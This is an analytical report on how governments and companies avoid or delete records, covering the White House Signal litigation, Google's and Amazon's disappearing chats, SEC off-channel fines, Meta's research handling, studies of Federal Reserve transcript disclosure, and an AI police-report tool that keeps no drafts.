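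White House guidance issued the next day still told staff to preserve emails and files, but made the exception for text messages described earlier. Four groups, including CREW and American Oversight, sued in two cases. On 20 May Judge John Bates granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a lawsuit continues. One of his reasons, given in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026), was that under the exception "almost no texts would ever be preserved". Staff were to keep a text if it held unique information, but the guidance also encouraged them to copy such information into an email or memo. The text was then no longer unique, so they could delete it.

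He found a substantial risk of loss for messages on personal devices, records that the president or vice president create themselves, and records that the president discards. He was less concerned about official phones because the White House's technology director had stated that a database archives texts sent from them. At the hearing, the government's lawyer conceded that records the president creates on a personal device would typically have historical value and that White House systems would not save them automatically. The lawyer also could not say that the president would notify the Archivist before disposing of records, as the act requires.

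Bates held that the act is probably constitutional because Congress may declare future presidential records to be federal property and regulate them as such. He also noted that the Office of Legal Counsel had told Congress, while the act was being passed, that it raised no substantial separation-of-powers problem. The plaintiffs did not need to prove that anyone had already destroyed a particular message, so the ruling is evidence only of a risk that records would be lost.

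The injunction took effect on 26 May. It covers Signal messages about official work, according to CREW's *Judge rules Trump White House must comply with Presidential Records Act* (2026). CBS News reported that it binds White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, her deputy Stephen Miller and the National Security Council, among others, but not President Trump or Vice President Vance. Courts generally may not order a president to carry out official duties. Bates pointed out that when the president sends a record to an aide, the aide must keep it. The injunction does not cover anything the president writes but does not share with his staff.

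The government appealed, arguing only that the whole act is unconstitutional, according to American Oversight's *Watchdogs, Historians Urge Appeals Court to Uphold Order Blocking Trump's Evasion* (2026). Three judges of the federal appeals court in Washington heard the case on 16 October and pressed the government's lawyer to identify any limit on a president's authority over his own work documents, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Questions Trump Records Ownership Claim*. The court appears not to have ruled as of early December 2026.

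The case may well go further. In NPR's *Do Americans own the president's papers?* (2026), Michael Edney, a conservative lawyer who worked in the George W. Bush administration, said he thinks the current administration wants the Supreme Court to decide it. Edney believes Congress could probably pass a "thoughtful" law on preserving records. He objects to the parts of the present act that give Congress automatic access and presume that the public will eventually see the papers. If the courts agreed, a president might still have to keep records, but fewer people would have a right to read them.

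### How good are the officials' reasons?

Security was a serious concern for the members of the Signal chat. In December 2024, after Chinese hackers broke into American phone networks, the US cybersecurity agency had urged senior officials to use apps with end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and recipient read a message. But a user can have encryption without turning on a deletion timer. Deleting messages does reduce what a thief can find on a stolen phone. That benefit could not justify discussing the timing of air strikes on a personal phone, since the government has classified systems for that purpose.

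A badly protected archive can undo the security benefit of encrypting messages. In spring 2025 a photographer captured Waltz using TeleMessage, a modified version of Signal that saves copies of messages. Within days a hacker had broken into the company's systems. The breach is a reason to build a safer archive for officials' messages.

The need for speed explains why officials send a text instead of a memo, but not why they delete it. Officials have 20 days to copy a private message, which is ample time, and keeping messages from the White House's official phones takes no effort. The *Brief of Amici Curiae by Former National Archives and Records Administration Officials* (2026) describes the burden of the Presidential Records Act as minimal, and the government gave Bates no evidence of what compliance costs. Speed is a better excuse for not writing up a conversation, because someone has to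 stop to do it, although a two-line note of the decision takes little time.

Officials are surely right that most of their messages are trivial, and even the Presidential Records Act lets a president dispose of papers without lasting value after consulting the Archivist. But the person deciding what is trivial may also have something to hide, and deletion prevents anyone from checking the decision. Sturgeon said that she had not made decisions over WhatsApp and that the important points were in official files. Yet messages kept by her chief of staff show the two of them discussing restrictions on pubs and restaurants. The Commission may be right that von der Leyen's texts only arranged calls, but nobody outside it can now confirm that. Officials can also make honest mistakes about what to keep, and Bates warned that staff may not recognise which details will matter later.

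The strongest defence of avoiding records is that it protects candour. Advisers may hold back unpopular advice if they expect it to appear in a newspaper, and the Trump administration argued that the Presidential Records Act has this effect. Bates answered that the act already delays disclosure. The public must normally wait five years after a president leaves office, and the president can extend this to 12 years for some categories, including confidential advice. A former president can also go to court to keep privileged material secret.

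Twenty-five former senior national security officials, who had served presidents of both parties, told the appeals court that the act had not discouraged candid advice, according to American Oversight's *Lawmakers, National Security Veterans, and Former U.S. Archivists Urge Appeals Court* (2026). Their testimony is useful because they worked under the law, but they had chosen to defend it, and an adviser who held back might not admit it. Determining whether disclosure laws make officials write less would require broader evidence than this lawsuit provides.

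Some of the same officials described what a new administration loses without its predecessors' papers. The papers often contain the only notes of a president's conversations with foreign leaders, and without them a foreign government could misrepresent what an earlier president had promised. John Bellinger, legal adviser to the National Security Council under George W. Bush, told NPR that he and his colleagues sometimes requested Bill Clinton's papers to learn what Clinton and foreign leaders had told each other. They could have used those records even if the papers had been closed to the public for years.

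## How have companies avoided leaving records?

Most private companies have no general duty to document their decisions, so an executive can usually settle a matter by phone without breaking a records law. Companies also choose their messaging software and how long it keeps messages. Once a company expects a lawsuit or investigation, however, it must preserve the records it has. Google let a timer delete staff chats after this duty began, and Amazon and Meta face related accusations. Banks and brokers must keep business messages whether or not anyone is suing.

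### Google's 24-hour chats

In September 2008 Kent Walker, then Google's general counsel, sent staff a memo asking them to think twice before writing about "hot topics". The memo mentioned several significant legal and regulatory matters and announced that the company's internal chat would be off the record by default. Edelman quotes the memo in *Google Android Tying Confirmed Unlawful*, along with many later court filings. He is a longtime critic of Google, and much of his material comes from its opponents. According to a Justice Department motion, Google generally kept "history on" chats for 30 days to 18 months and "history off" chats for 24 hours.

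A Google training programme called "Communicate with Care" advised staff that an off-the-record chat was better than an email for sensitive topics, because the company did not retain such chats. Senior executives used off-the-record chats too. Susan Wojcicki, then head of YouTube, suggested that a colleague send something by chat because it was off the record. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, asked in one group chat whether someone could turn the history off.

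The training also covered emails, which Google did keep. In the United States, attorney-client privilege lets a client withhold confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, but copying a lawyer on a business discussion does not make it privileged. Google told employees to address an email to a lawyer, mark it as privileged and ask the lawyer a question, according to 404 Media's *Here's 22 Examples of Google Employees Trying to Avoid Creating Evidence*. Pichai admitted he had marked some emails as privileged only to show they were confidential. In a case about online advertising, Google eventually dropped or reduced its privilege claims over more than 40,000 documents.

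Google kept automatically deleting chats after lawsuits began. It told employees under a litigation hold to switch history on when they discussed a relevant subject, so each employee had to decide in every chat what a court might want. Texas and other states, suing over advertising, said that Google did not give this instruction until October 2021 and never checked whether anyone followed it. Their expert examined a partial log covering 21,269 messages and calculated that Google had lost at least 18,566 of them, or 87 per cent. He also found that none of the employees in the log had personally switched history on. These figures come from the states' own expert, but they suggest that the instruction achieved very little.

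Google has denied mishandling evidence. It compared chats to phone calls and in-person conversations, which few companies record, and said it aimed to keep useful data and discard trivia. The comparison is partly fair, since much office chat replaces brief conversations in person. But employees also used chat for substantial business, and could write things there that the training discouraged them from putting in an email.

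### Three judges and the same missing chats

Judge James Donato in San Francisco was the first to penalise Google for failing to preserve chats. He was hearing a case brought by Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, over Google's app store. In March 2023 he ordered Google to pay legal fees, as JD Supra's *Antitrust Sanctions* recounts. He waited to hear more evidence before deciding whether to penalise Google further.

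At the trial that November, Walker suggested that chats differed from email because staff did not use them for business. Donato replied that Pichai's testimony refuted this, according to The Verge's *Judge James Donato rejects Google’s assertion* (2023). He then told the jurors that they could, but did not have to, infer that the missing chats would have hurt Google. Donato called this a proportionate remedy for Google's intentional failure to preserve them. The jury found for Epic in December, but it is not publicly known whether the instruction affected the verdict.

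Judge Amit Mehta heard the government's case about Google's search engine in Washington, without a jury. In August 2024 he ruled that Google had broken antitrust law but imposed no sanction over the chats, explaining that the presumptions the government wanted "do not move the needle" on liability, according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge who ruled against Google is 'taken aback'*. He still criticized Google severely, saying it was no wonder the case lacked the blunt messages that had helped the government in its earlier case against Microsoft, because Google had trained its staff not to create "bad" evidence. He warned that a company which relies on employees to identify and preserve evidence "does so at its own peril".

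In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema, in Virginia, reached much the same result in the government's advertising case. She wrote that Google's "systemic disregard" of evidence rules and its misuse of privilege might well deserve sanctions. Bloomberg Government's *Google Illegally Monopolized Ad Tech Markets, Judge Says* reports that she imposed none because she could rule for the government on the evidence available.

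Much of the difference between the judges came from timing. Donato had to instruct jurors before they reached a verdict, while Mehta and Brinkema could first see whether the surviving evidence was enough. Waiting avoids punishing a party for a gap that did not change the result. But it also means that a company that loses anyway faces almost no added penalty for deleting records, and a plaintiff with too little evidence may never sue.

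Brinkema rejected the government's claim that Google monopolised a third market, for networks serving advertisers, according to IPWatchdog's *In Latest Antitrust Blow for Google* (2025). Internal chats might have helped the government with this claim, but probably not much, because she relied partly on evidence that advertisers could move their spending elsewhere.

On 8 February 2023, Google ended the automatic deletion that the Justice Department had complained of, and later that year it turned history on by default for all employees. Epic's lawyer suggested to Walker that Google had done so because it "got caught". Walker answered that Google had found employees were not following its directions. The change came after years of litigation and about 15 years after the memo.

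### Amazon's Signal messages

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition and consumer law, sued Amazon in September 2023, accusing it of illegally maintaining a monopoly in online retail. The FTC alleged that Amazon executives had used disappearing messages on Signal, an app the company did not control, and had destroyed more than two years' worth of communications, from June 2019 to at least early 2022.

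In April 2024 the FTC asked the court to order Amazon to hand over its instructions to staff about preserving messages. Its motion named founder Jeff Bezos and his successor as chief executive, Andy Jassy, among the Signal users. The FTC said that Amazon waited more than 15 months after learning of the investigation before telling employees to preserve Signal messages, and that some executives kept setting messages to disappear even after that.

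Amazon called the allegation baseless. It said it had told the FTC years earlier about employees' limited use of Signal, collected the conversations from their phones and let FTC staff inspect them. But Amazon could collect only the messages that had not been deleted. Some of the deleted messages may have been personal or trivial, and executives' use of a deletion timer doesn't show what they discussed. No court appears to have found that Amazon committed spoliation.

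In January 2024 the FTC and the Justice Department updated the standard letters and demands they send to companies under investigation. The new language states explicitly that the duty to preserve documents covers ephemeral messaging and workplace chat tools. The agencies said the duty was not new and warned that failing to preserve such messages could lead to obstruction of justice charges. A Justice Department official said companies could no longer feign ignorance of the duty.

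This language removes an excuse and may prompt a company's lawyers to ask executives which apps they use. However, a company receives it only after the agencies have opened an inquiry, and by then a timer may already have deleted years of messages.

### The rule for banks and brokers

US financial rules avoid this problem by requiring firms to keep business messages from the start. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires brokers to keep the business communications they send and receive for at least three years. Investment advisers must keep a narrower set of messages, including those about recommendations and orders, generally for five years. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) has similar rules for the firms it supervises, and it also requires swap dealers, which trade a type of derivative contract, to record phone calls that lead to a trade.

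The duty to keep records applies whatever device or app an employee uses. If a broker discusses a deal on WhatsApp from a personal phone and the firm does not archive the message, the firm is in breach. The SEC does not have to prove that the broker meant to hide anything or that the message would have mattered in a case. Under Rule 37(e), by contrast, courts can impose the heaviest sanctions only for intentional loss of evidence relevant to a lawsuit.

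The SEC's campaign against off-channel communication began in December 2021 with JPMorgan's brokerage business, which paid $125 million to the SEC and $75 million to the CFTC. Employees had broken company policy for years by discussing business over text, WhatsApp and personal email, and so had managers responsible for enforcing that policy. The SEC said the missing messages had also affected other investigations, because the firm had answered document requests without searching employees' personal devices.

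In September 2022 the SEC fined 16 firms a total of $1.1 billion, and the CFTC added about $710 million on the same day. By November 2024 the SEC counted more than 100 firms charged and more than $2 billion in penalties since the campaign began. In January 2025 it announced settlements totaling about $63 million with 12 more firms. Including the CFTC's penalties, the total exceeds $3 billion.

Penalties depended partly on how a firm behaved after the violations. In September 2024 the investment bank Qatalyst Partners paid no penalty because it had reported its own violations, cooperated and fixed the problem. Firms also passed some of the cost to the employees responsible. Morgan Stanley reportedly docked their pay by amounts from a few thousand dollars to more than $1 million each.

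Enforcement has weakened since then. Two Republican commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, used the Qatalyst settlement to call for a new approach to these cases, and their party took control of the SEC in January 2025. Paul Atkins, who became chair that April, has emphasized fraud that harms investors. The SEC appears to have announced no comparable round of fines since January 2025, although the duty to keep messages remains.

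The critics have a point, since many of the messages were probably harmless and employees often texted because their clients did. But regulators can enforce the banks' rule without knowing what the missing messages contained, which they would need to know if they punished only messages linked to fraud. Apart from the CFTC's rule on calls, however, the banks' rule mostly covers written communication, so two bankers who want no record can usually still talk in person.

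### Research that a company stops or softens

A company can also avoid damaging evidence by not investigating whether its product is harmful. In September 2025, two former Meta researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, told a US Senate subcommittee that Meta's lawyers had limited or erased research on the dangers its virtual-reality products posed to children. According to *The Washington Post*, they and four other current and former employees had given Congress internal documents. They said the lawyers had tightened control over sensitive research after 2021, when former employee Frances Haugen leaked studies of Instagram's effects on teenagers.

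Sattizahn described an interview with a family in Germany in which a teenage boy said that adults had sexually propositioned his brother in virtual reality. The brother was under ten. Sattizahn said that his manager then ordered the recording and the written notes of the boy's account deleted.

Meta dismissed the allegations as a false narrative built from selected documents. It said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including youth safety, in its virtual-reality division since the start of 2022, but that number does not show whether lawyers blocked the most uncomfortable questions. Meta also said privacy rules require it to delete data collected from children under 13 without a parent's consent. Those rules could justify deleting a child's words, but Meta could probably have kept an anonymous note that a family had reported abuse.

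According to court filings by school districts suing Meta, the company halted a study after finding in 2020 that people who stopped using Facebook for a week felt less depressed, anxious and lonely. Meta said the study's method was flawed. Researchers do abandon flawed studies, so outsiders would need to see the design and early results to judge that explanation.

### The lawyers' advice in court

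Courts have examined how Meta handled research, using four internal documents from November 2022 to July 2023 in which researchers recounted advice from the company's lawyers. A large group of lawsuits over social media's harm to teenagers was already under way by then.

Judge Yvonne Williams described four documents concerning Meta in the Superior Court of the District of Columbia's *Order Granting the District’s Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*, issued on 23 October 2025. Two concerned advice to remove passages showing that Meta knew teenagers were developmentally vulnerable, because government enforcers might use those passages. A third discussed lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health. The fourth concerned changes to a presentation for executives about harmful content.

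Meta claimed attorney-client privilege over the documents. Judge Williams rejected the claim under the crime-fraud exception, which removes the privilege when a client uses legal advice to further a crime, fraud or similar misconduct. She found probable cause to believe that Meta had sought and followed advice to obscure its potential liability, but did not decide whether it had done so. Meta replied that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*.

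Two courts in California considered the same documents and upheld the privilege. The federal court's reasoning, described by Berman (2026) in *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged*, depended on earlier drafts having survived. Meta had already produced seven versions of one study and confirmed that it still held the versions that predated the lawyers' advice. The court ordered Meta to hand those over so that the plaintiffs could compare the texts. If the drafts did not exist, the plaintiffs could raise the matter again.

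A state judge in Los Angeles went further and held that advice about the direction of future research, and about whether to publish the findings, is privileged as long as nobody destroys evidence or conceals it in litigation. Under that ruling, a company can get confidential legal advice not to run a study. Its opponents can point out that the study doesn't exist, but they can't obtain the lawyers' advice about it.

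Two business groups, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice, defended this position in their *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026). They argued that lawyers routinely stop employees from presenting a guess as the company's conclusion, or from writing "this is negligence" when the employees are not qualified to judge. That advice is sensible, and a company could hardly get it if every such conversation might reach its opponents. But correcting an inaccurate sentence is different from removing an accurate one because a regulator might read it. As Williams described the first two documents, the lawyers were concerned about who might use the findings.

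In July 2026 the District's highest court refused to overturn Williams's orders. To win, Meta had to show that the record "clearly and indisputably" ruled out her conclusion, according to MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (2026). The refusal left the disagreement with the California courts unresolved.

The advice then came up at a federal trial in California in August 2026. The states suing Meta showed that Instagram's lawyers had removed data from a presentation on teenagers' safety to reduce the "litigation exposure risk" of Adam Mosseri, who runs Instagram. Law360's *'News To Me'* reports that he told the court "this is all news to me". If the data never reached Mosseri, the edit kept it from the person best placed to act on it as well as from any future investigator.

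Meta settled claims by 47 states for $17 billion later that month, according to AP's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). The claims concerned harm to young users, and the payment was not a penalty for missing or altered research.

### Which conduct drew a penalty?

The table counts only consequences imposed because of the records themselves.

| Case | Conduct found or alleged | Consequence for the records |
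|---|---|---|
| Google, app store | Chats deleted after the duty to preserve began | Legal fees and an optional adverse inference |
| Google, search and advertising | The same chat policy and misuse of privilege | Criticism, but no sanction in the government's two cases |
| Amazon | Alleged use of disappearing messages during an investigation | No known penalty |
| Banks and brokers | Business messages on channels the firm did not archive | More than $3 billion in fines |
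| Meta | Lawyers' advice to limit or change research | Loss of privilege over four documents in one court |

Regulators imposed fines most reliably where a rule already required the record and they did not have to prove a motive. Elsewhere, a penalty depended on whether a judge thought the lost record mattered to the case. No court penalised anyone for choosing not to write something down or not to carry out a study.

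It is harder to say whether the penalties exceeded the benefit, because the value of a missing record depends on what it contained. A company deciding in advance would also consider the chance of not being caught. Suppose that deleting a set of messages would save it $10 million in a lawsuit, and that it has a one-in-five chance of being caught. The penalty would have to exceed $50 million for deletion to lose money on average, since the company would pay it only one time in five.

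The banks' fines probably passed that test for ordinary messages, which staff sent outside approved channels mostly for convenience, but they were small relative to the banks' profits. JPMorgan's $200 million fine equaled about a day and a half of its 2021 earnings. A message that concealed a serious fraud could have been worth far more than the fine to the people who sent it.

Google's penalty looks too small. Paying its opponents' fees in one dispute was a trivial cost for a company of its size, and Edelman concluded that its conduct had brought "no real penalty to date". The adverse inference was potentially more damaging, but its effect on the jury is unknown. But Google still lost all three cases despite the missing chats. Any larger benefit would have come from claims that opponents dropped, settled cheaply or never thought to bring, and those are impossible to count.

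Meta may have lost more than it gained from the advice that came to light. The lawyers' edits gave the states vivid evidence, although nobody can tell how much it added to the settlement. The advice could be used against Meta only because researchers had written about it in chats that the company kept. If the lawyers had spoken to the researchers in person and nobody had made a note, Meta would have faced little risk in court.

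## Do disclosure rules make people write less down?

Google warned its staff to be careful about what they wrote because it was facing lawsuits. If people avoid making records when they expect outsiders to read them, a law requiring organisations to keep AI logs could leave overseers with fewer records than before. Opponents of disclosure rules often predict such a "chilling effect".

People could react to a disclosure rule in three ways: they could write less, write just as much but leave out their doubts and disagreements, or keep the official record looking normal and have the real discussion somewhere else. Overseers may notice a thin file, but the second and third reactions can leave a file that looks complete.

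### The transcripts nobody expected

The best evidence comes from the Federal Open Market Committee, the Federal Reserve committee that sets US interest rates. From the 1970s, staff taped its meetings to help them write the minutes. Members knew about the taping but thought staff erased the tapes afterwards. Staff did record over the tapes, but first they typed out nearly everything and filed the transcripts.

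Most members of the Federal Reserve's policy committee learned of the transcripts of its meetings during a conference call on 15 October 1993, when Congress was pressing the Federal Reserve to be more open. The committee soon agreed to publish the old transcripts five years after each meeting, and later extended this to new ones. Alan Greenspan, then chairman, had warned Congress that publication would turn the public record into "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

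Researchers can therefore compare what members said when they expected no lasting record with what they said when they expected the public to read every word. Nearly complete transcripts exist for both periods, which avoids the usual obstacle to studying missing records. The news also surprised most members, so few of them had changed how they spoke before hearing it.

*Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Meade and Stasavage, 2008) examines Federal Reserve meetings from 1989 to 1997. At each meeting, Greenspan proposed an interest rate and the other members responded in turn. After 1993, members were less likely to speak against his proposal, even after allowing for economic conditions and inflation forecasts. Meade and Stasavage also examined the formal votes. The Federal Reserve had published these all along, so publishing transcripts should not have affected them, and in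 their model it did not.

The raw counts of dissent are harder to interpret. Swank, Swank and Visser (2006), in *Transparency and Pre-meetings*, counted dissents by voting members in the data that Meade (2005), in *The FOMC*, had compiled from the transcripts. Members spoke against the chairman's proposal 48 times out of 325 (about 15 per cent) in the 32 meetings from 1989 to 1992, compared with 27 times out of 320 (about 8 per cent) in the 32 meetings from 1994 to 1997. Dissenting votes fell even more steeply, from 35 to 13. Perhaps members who had kept quiet in the discussion felt unable to vote against the chairman afterwards. Or perhaps the economy gave them less to disagree about, in which case publication caused only part of the fall in spoken dissent. The conclusion that publication reduced dissent therefore depends on how well the model accounts for the economy.

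### Blander debate and better preparation

Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, studied how members spoke as well as whether they dissented. They compared the four years before the change with the four years after, and analysed two parts of each meeting separately. In the first, members described the economy using material they had prepared over several weeks. In the second, members debated the interest rate, reacting to Greenspan and to each other. The researchers counted words, statements, questions and numbers, and measured which subjects each member covered using software that groups related words into topics.

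A before-and-after comparison could mislead because the economy changed and because the Federal Reserve began lightly editing the transcripts after 1993, which may have removed short interjections. Hansen and colleagues therefore also compared newcomers with veterans. Outsiders know less about a newcomer's ability, so newcomers have more to gain or lose from published remarks. If newcomers changed more than veterans in the same meetings, the economy is unlikely to be the reason, since it affected both groups.

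The table gives the changes as percentages of the average before November 1993. The newcomer columns show how much more a newcomer changed than a colleague with 20 more years at the Federal Reserve.

| Measure | Economy discussion, all members | Economy discussion, newcomers | Interest-rate debate, all members | Interest-rate debate, newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | +10% (weak evidence) | No clear difference | +30% | No clear difference |
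| Statements | No clear change | No clear difference | −16% | −34% |
| Questions | No clear change | No clear difference | −29% | −52% |
| Numbers | +53% | +48% | +45% | +78% |

Members did not say less. In the interest-rate debate they spoke less often but at greater length, asked fewer questions and quoted more figures, as people tend to do when they read from a script. Hansen and colleagues repeated the newcomer comparison as if the change had happened in October 1990 and found almost no effects. This makes it less likely that newcomers were already shifting toward this behavior before the real change.

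Newcomers seem to have prepared more. Relative to veterans, they used more data and covered more subjects than before when they described the economy. In the interest-rate debate, they became more cautious and covered fewer subjects. The estimated probability that they would not dissent from Greenspan's proposal rose by 3.5 per cent relative to veterans, though this result lost statistical significance when the researchers sorted the text into 70 topics instead of 40.

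To weigh the better preparation against the greater caution, Hansen and colleagues measured whether subjects one member raised came up later in other members' remarks. Newcomers' influence on Greenspan at the following meeting rose by 2 to 12 per cent relative to veterans', depending on how the researchers measured similarity. They concluded that better preparation helped at least as much as conformity hurt, but not that interest-rate decisions improved. Influence is an imperfect measure of useful information, since colleagues may take up a subject because it is safe.

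*Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello, 2026) addresses the quality of members' advice more directly. It analyses 5,570 recommendations from 347 meetings between 1970 and 2008. After the change, disagreement with the chair fell by about 10 percentage points among governors and 4 among regional presidents. Using a model, the paper estimates that members recommended the right policy for the state of the economy more often overall when they expected publication, but less often during booms.

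Iaryczower and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to members suppressing their personal leanings towards high or low rates to appear competent and unbiased. Some of the lost dissent may therefore have been bias. But the evidence for the improvement is weaker than the evidence for the fall in disagreement, because nobody can directly observe which recommendation was right, so the researchers had to infer it with a model.

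### Did the argument move elsewhere?

Greenspan also predicted that members would start settling matters in private before the meeting. According to Swank and colleagues, experts who disagree in public risk looking less competent, so a committee that must publish its discussion has a reason to agree on its position beforehand.

Laurence Meyer, a governor from 1996 to 2002, confirmed that such conversations happened. He wrote that Greenspan at first visited governors individually, and later used a meeting of the governors on the day before the full committee met. Meyer called that meeting a "much truer give-and-take". The regional presidents did not take part, which may be why the governors' behaviour changed more. In the data Swank and colleagues used, the governors' spoken dissents fell from 17 to 5, and the presidents' from 31 to 22.

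Calomiris (2020) also argues that members negotiate embarrassing disagreements outside the meeting. His figures imply that governors cast 204 of the 373 dissenting votes from 1957 to 1993, but only 4 of the 76 from 1994 to 2013.

These accounts show that important discussion took place off the record, but they do not show that publication was the cause. Meyer arrived three years after the change, so he could not compare the two periods from experience, and Greenspan may have canvassed governors before the change too. Private talks among governors also cannot explain all the results, because the main effects Hansen and colleagues found became stronger when they left out every governor except the chairman.

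By 2015, the Bank of England's interest-rate committee was debating freely on the first day of its meetings and reading prepared statements on the second. That year, the bank committed to publishing transcripts of the second day after eight years, but decided to leave the first day's discussion unpublished. Hansen and colleagues favour this arrangement because it encourages members to prepare without making them cautious in debate. But the public cannot see which arguments changed a member's mind.

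### Freedom of information laws

Members of the Federal Reserve's committee could not stop staff from transcribing what they said. Officials covered by a freedom of information law can usually choose what to write down, so these laws are a better test of whether people write less.

Canada's access law took effect in 1983. Archivists at the country's National Archives later compared government files from before and after that date, expecting to find that the law had damaged record-keeping. They found no evidence that it had (Badgley, Dixon and Dozois, *In Search of the Chill*, 2003). For example, the files on Prime Minister Brian Mulroney's visit to Moscow in 1993 were as detailed as those on Pierre Trudeau's in 1971, even though officials had a secure telephone line to Moscow by 1993. Files on 24 aircraft showed no change that the archivists could link to the law.

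A fisheries committee's minutes were considerably shorter in the 1980s and 1990s than in the previous two decades, and an environmental advisory council's were mostly shorter after 1985. The archivists attributed this to administrative needs and the minute-takers' style, and said they had no direct evidence that the law was responsible. But officials rarely write down that they are avoiding disclosure, so the lack of direct evidence is only weak evidence that the law had no effect.

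The archivists did discuss one committee that had recorded such a motive. In May 1989 the Canadian Blood Committee, which handled blood supply policy, voted unanimously to destroy the recordings and transcripts of its meetings so that nobody could request them. The decision came to light because the committee's own records mentioned it. This case involved destroying records rather than not creating them, but it shows that the access law could make officials want to get rid of records.

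Badgley and colleagues called their study preliminary and acknowledged that the sample was small. The sample was also likely to miss any reduction in what officials wrote down. It included only files that had reached the archives, and officials had little reason to leave gaps in several of these, such as aircraft safety records, because they needed them for their work or the law required them. An informal note about a minister's doubts is easier to leave unwritten, and its absence is much harder to notice.

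*Does FOI Work?* (2010), by Robert Hazell, Ben Worthy and Mark Glover of University College London, examined Britain's Freedom of Information Act, which took full effect in 2005. Drawing largely on interviews with officials, it found little evidence of a general chilling effect, but signs of one in some politically sensitive cases. Forsyth's *Access Law and Lost Records*, a commentary on the Canadian study, likewise concluded that there was no substantial body of evidence that access law had reduced record-making, although officials did use tactics to resist requests.

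Interviews also have weaknesses. A former minister who regrets an access law has a reason to blame it for poor records, and a serving official who avoids writing things down would have to admit misconduct to say so. Counting files is difficult too, because a missing document may have been lost or stored elsewhere. When the Canadian archivists found reports and plans missing from files on public works, they could not tell whether the gaps were intentional, and some of the papers were probably in regional offices.

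Over the same decades, governments adopted computers and email, and later text messaging, while some departments cut staff. A thinner paper file may therefore mean an official avoided writing, sent a message that nobody filed, or had no assistant to take minutes. Researchers who compare files from before and after the rules cannot separate these explanations unless they also have the messages.

Together, these studies suggest that disclosure rules are unlikely to cause a large fall in routine record-keeping. But they cannot rule out that officials write less about a few sensitive decisions, which are often the ones investigators most want to understand.

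### How far this applies to AI

Software can log AI use without anyone deciding to take notes. If a ministry keeps every exchange between its staff and a chatbot, an official can shorten the log only by using the chatbot less or changing the settings. Studies of freedom of information laws therefore apply mainly to records that people still write themselves, such as emails and minutes about what a test result means.

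The Federal Reserve is a closer comparison, because its members were also recorded automatically as they spoke. Their behaviour suggests that officials whose prompts are kept would keep using the chatbot but ask it fewer awkward questions. An analyst might stop asking for the weaknesses in a minister's plan, or might ask only after preparing a defence of it. These studies give no reason to expect an AI agent's activity log to become blander, because an agent, unlike an official, has no career to protect.

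A retention rule may also have a smaller effect than disclosure had at the Federal Reserve, because it could let only courts or auditors read the records, whereas Federal Reserve members expected that anyone could read their words under their names. In 1993 members learned at the same time that the transcripts had survived and that the public might read them, so the experiment cannot show how they would have reacted to retention alone. A five-year delay before publication did not prevent a reaction.

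People moving to another channel is probably a greater risk than people writing less down, although the evidence that disclosure rules cause such moves is weaker. An analyst could ask her question on a personal phone, or a manager could choose a product that stores nothing. Bankers used WhatsApp despite a strict duty to keep their messages, though mostly for convenience. If a retention rule covered only an organisation's official chatbot, staff could avoid it in the same way by using a different one.

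These studies provide even less evidence about whether developers would skip tests to avoid creating evaluation records. The law requires the Federal Reserve's committee to meet at least four times a year, so its members could not respond to publication by ceasing to meet. But a developer can skip an optional test, and the prospect of liability gives it a reason to.

Some of these reactions may be easier to measure for AI use than they were at the Federal Reserve. Researchers could compare organisations' logging settings and purchases before and after a retention rule took effect to see whether people were moving away from recorded tools, though they would miss anyone using AI on a personal phone.

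## How do public bodies use AI without leaving a record?

Some AI tools that public bodies buy keep very little record of their use, so officials who want to leave no record may not need a personal phone. For example, Draft One writes police reports from the audio on officers' body cameras. Its maker, Axon, also sells Tasers, body cameras and an online system where police departments store their footage.

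### Police reports without a first draft

Axon's software transcribes the audio soon after an officer stops recording. The officer chooses which recordings to use and enters the type of incident, the seriousness of any charge and whether there was an arrest. According to Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), the officer can also speak or type extra details. A version of ChatGPT then writes a narrative, leaving bracketed gaps where information is missing. It works only from the words, not the video. The officer fills the gaps, corrects mistakes and types their name under a statement that they have reviewed the text. If the department uses another company's records system, the officer copies the text into it.

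Draft One is software that drafts police reports from audio recordings. An investigation published in July 2025 by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, found that it saved neither the AI's draft nor any later version. Where officers copied the text into another system, the draft existed only in a browser tab and was erased when the tab closed. Nobody reading the finished report could tell which sentences came from the software. If the report stated that a suspect made a threatening gesture, the officer might have seen it, or the software might have generated that detail from the audio. A defence lawyer could check quoted speech against the recording, but would have to rely on the officer's memory to learn whether the officer or the software wrote the rest. EFF warned that an officer accused of lying in a report could blame the AI.

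At a roundtable about Draft One, an Axon product manager said the company did not store the original draft "by design", because "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for its customers. In a criminal case, disclosure means giving the defence the evidence it is entitled to see, so the remark suggests that Axon wanted to spare police and prosecutors from having to hand over a draft. In its user guide, Axon gives the milder reason that it wants to avoid leaving copies of reports outside the department's own records system.

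Draft One keeps an audit log of who requested a draft, which recordings they used, what type of incident they entered and whether they signed the statement. This can expose some misconduct. For example, Draft One blocks reports about felonies or arrests by default, and the log would show an officer changing the incident details to get past the block. Departments can also make officers change a minimum share of the words, set between 10 and 40 per cent, or have the software insert absurd sentences that the officer must delete, such as one about a spy ring of squirrels. These checks make it harder to submit a draft unread. But the log contains none of the draft's text, so a supervisor cannot see whether the officer corrected a false statement or merely reworded a true one.

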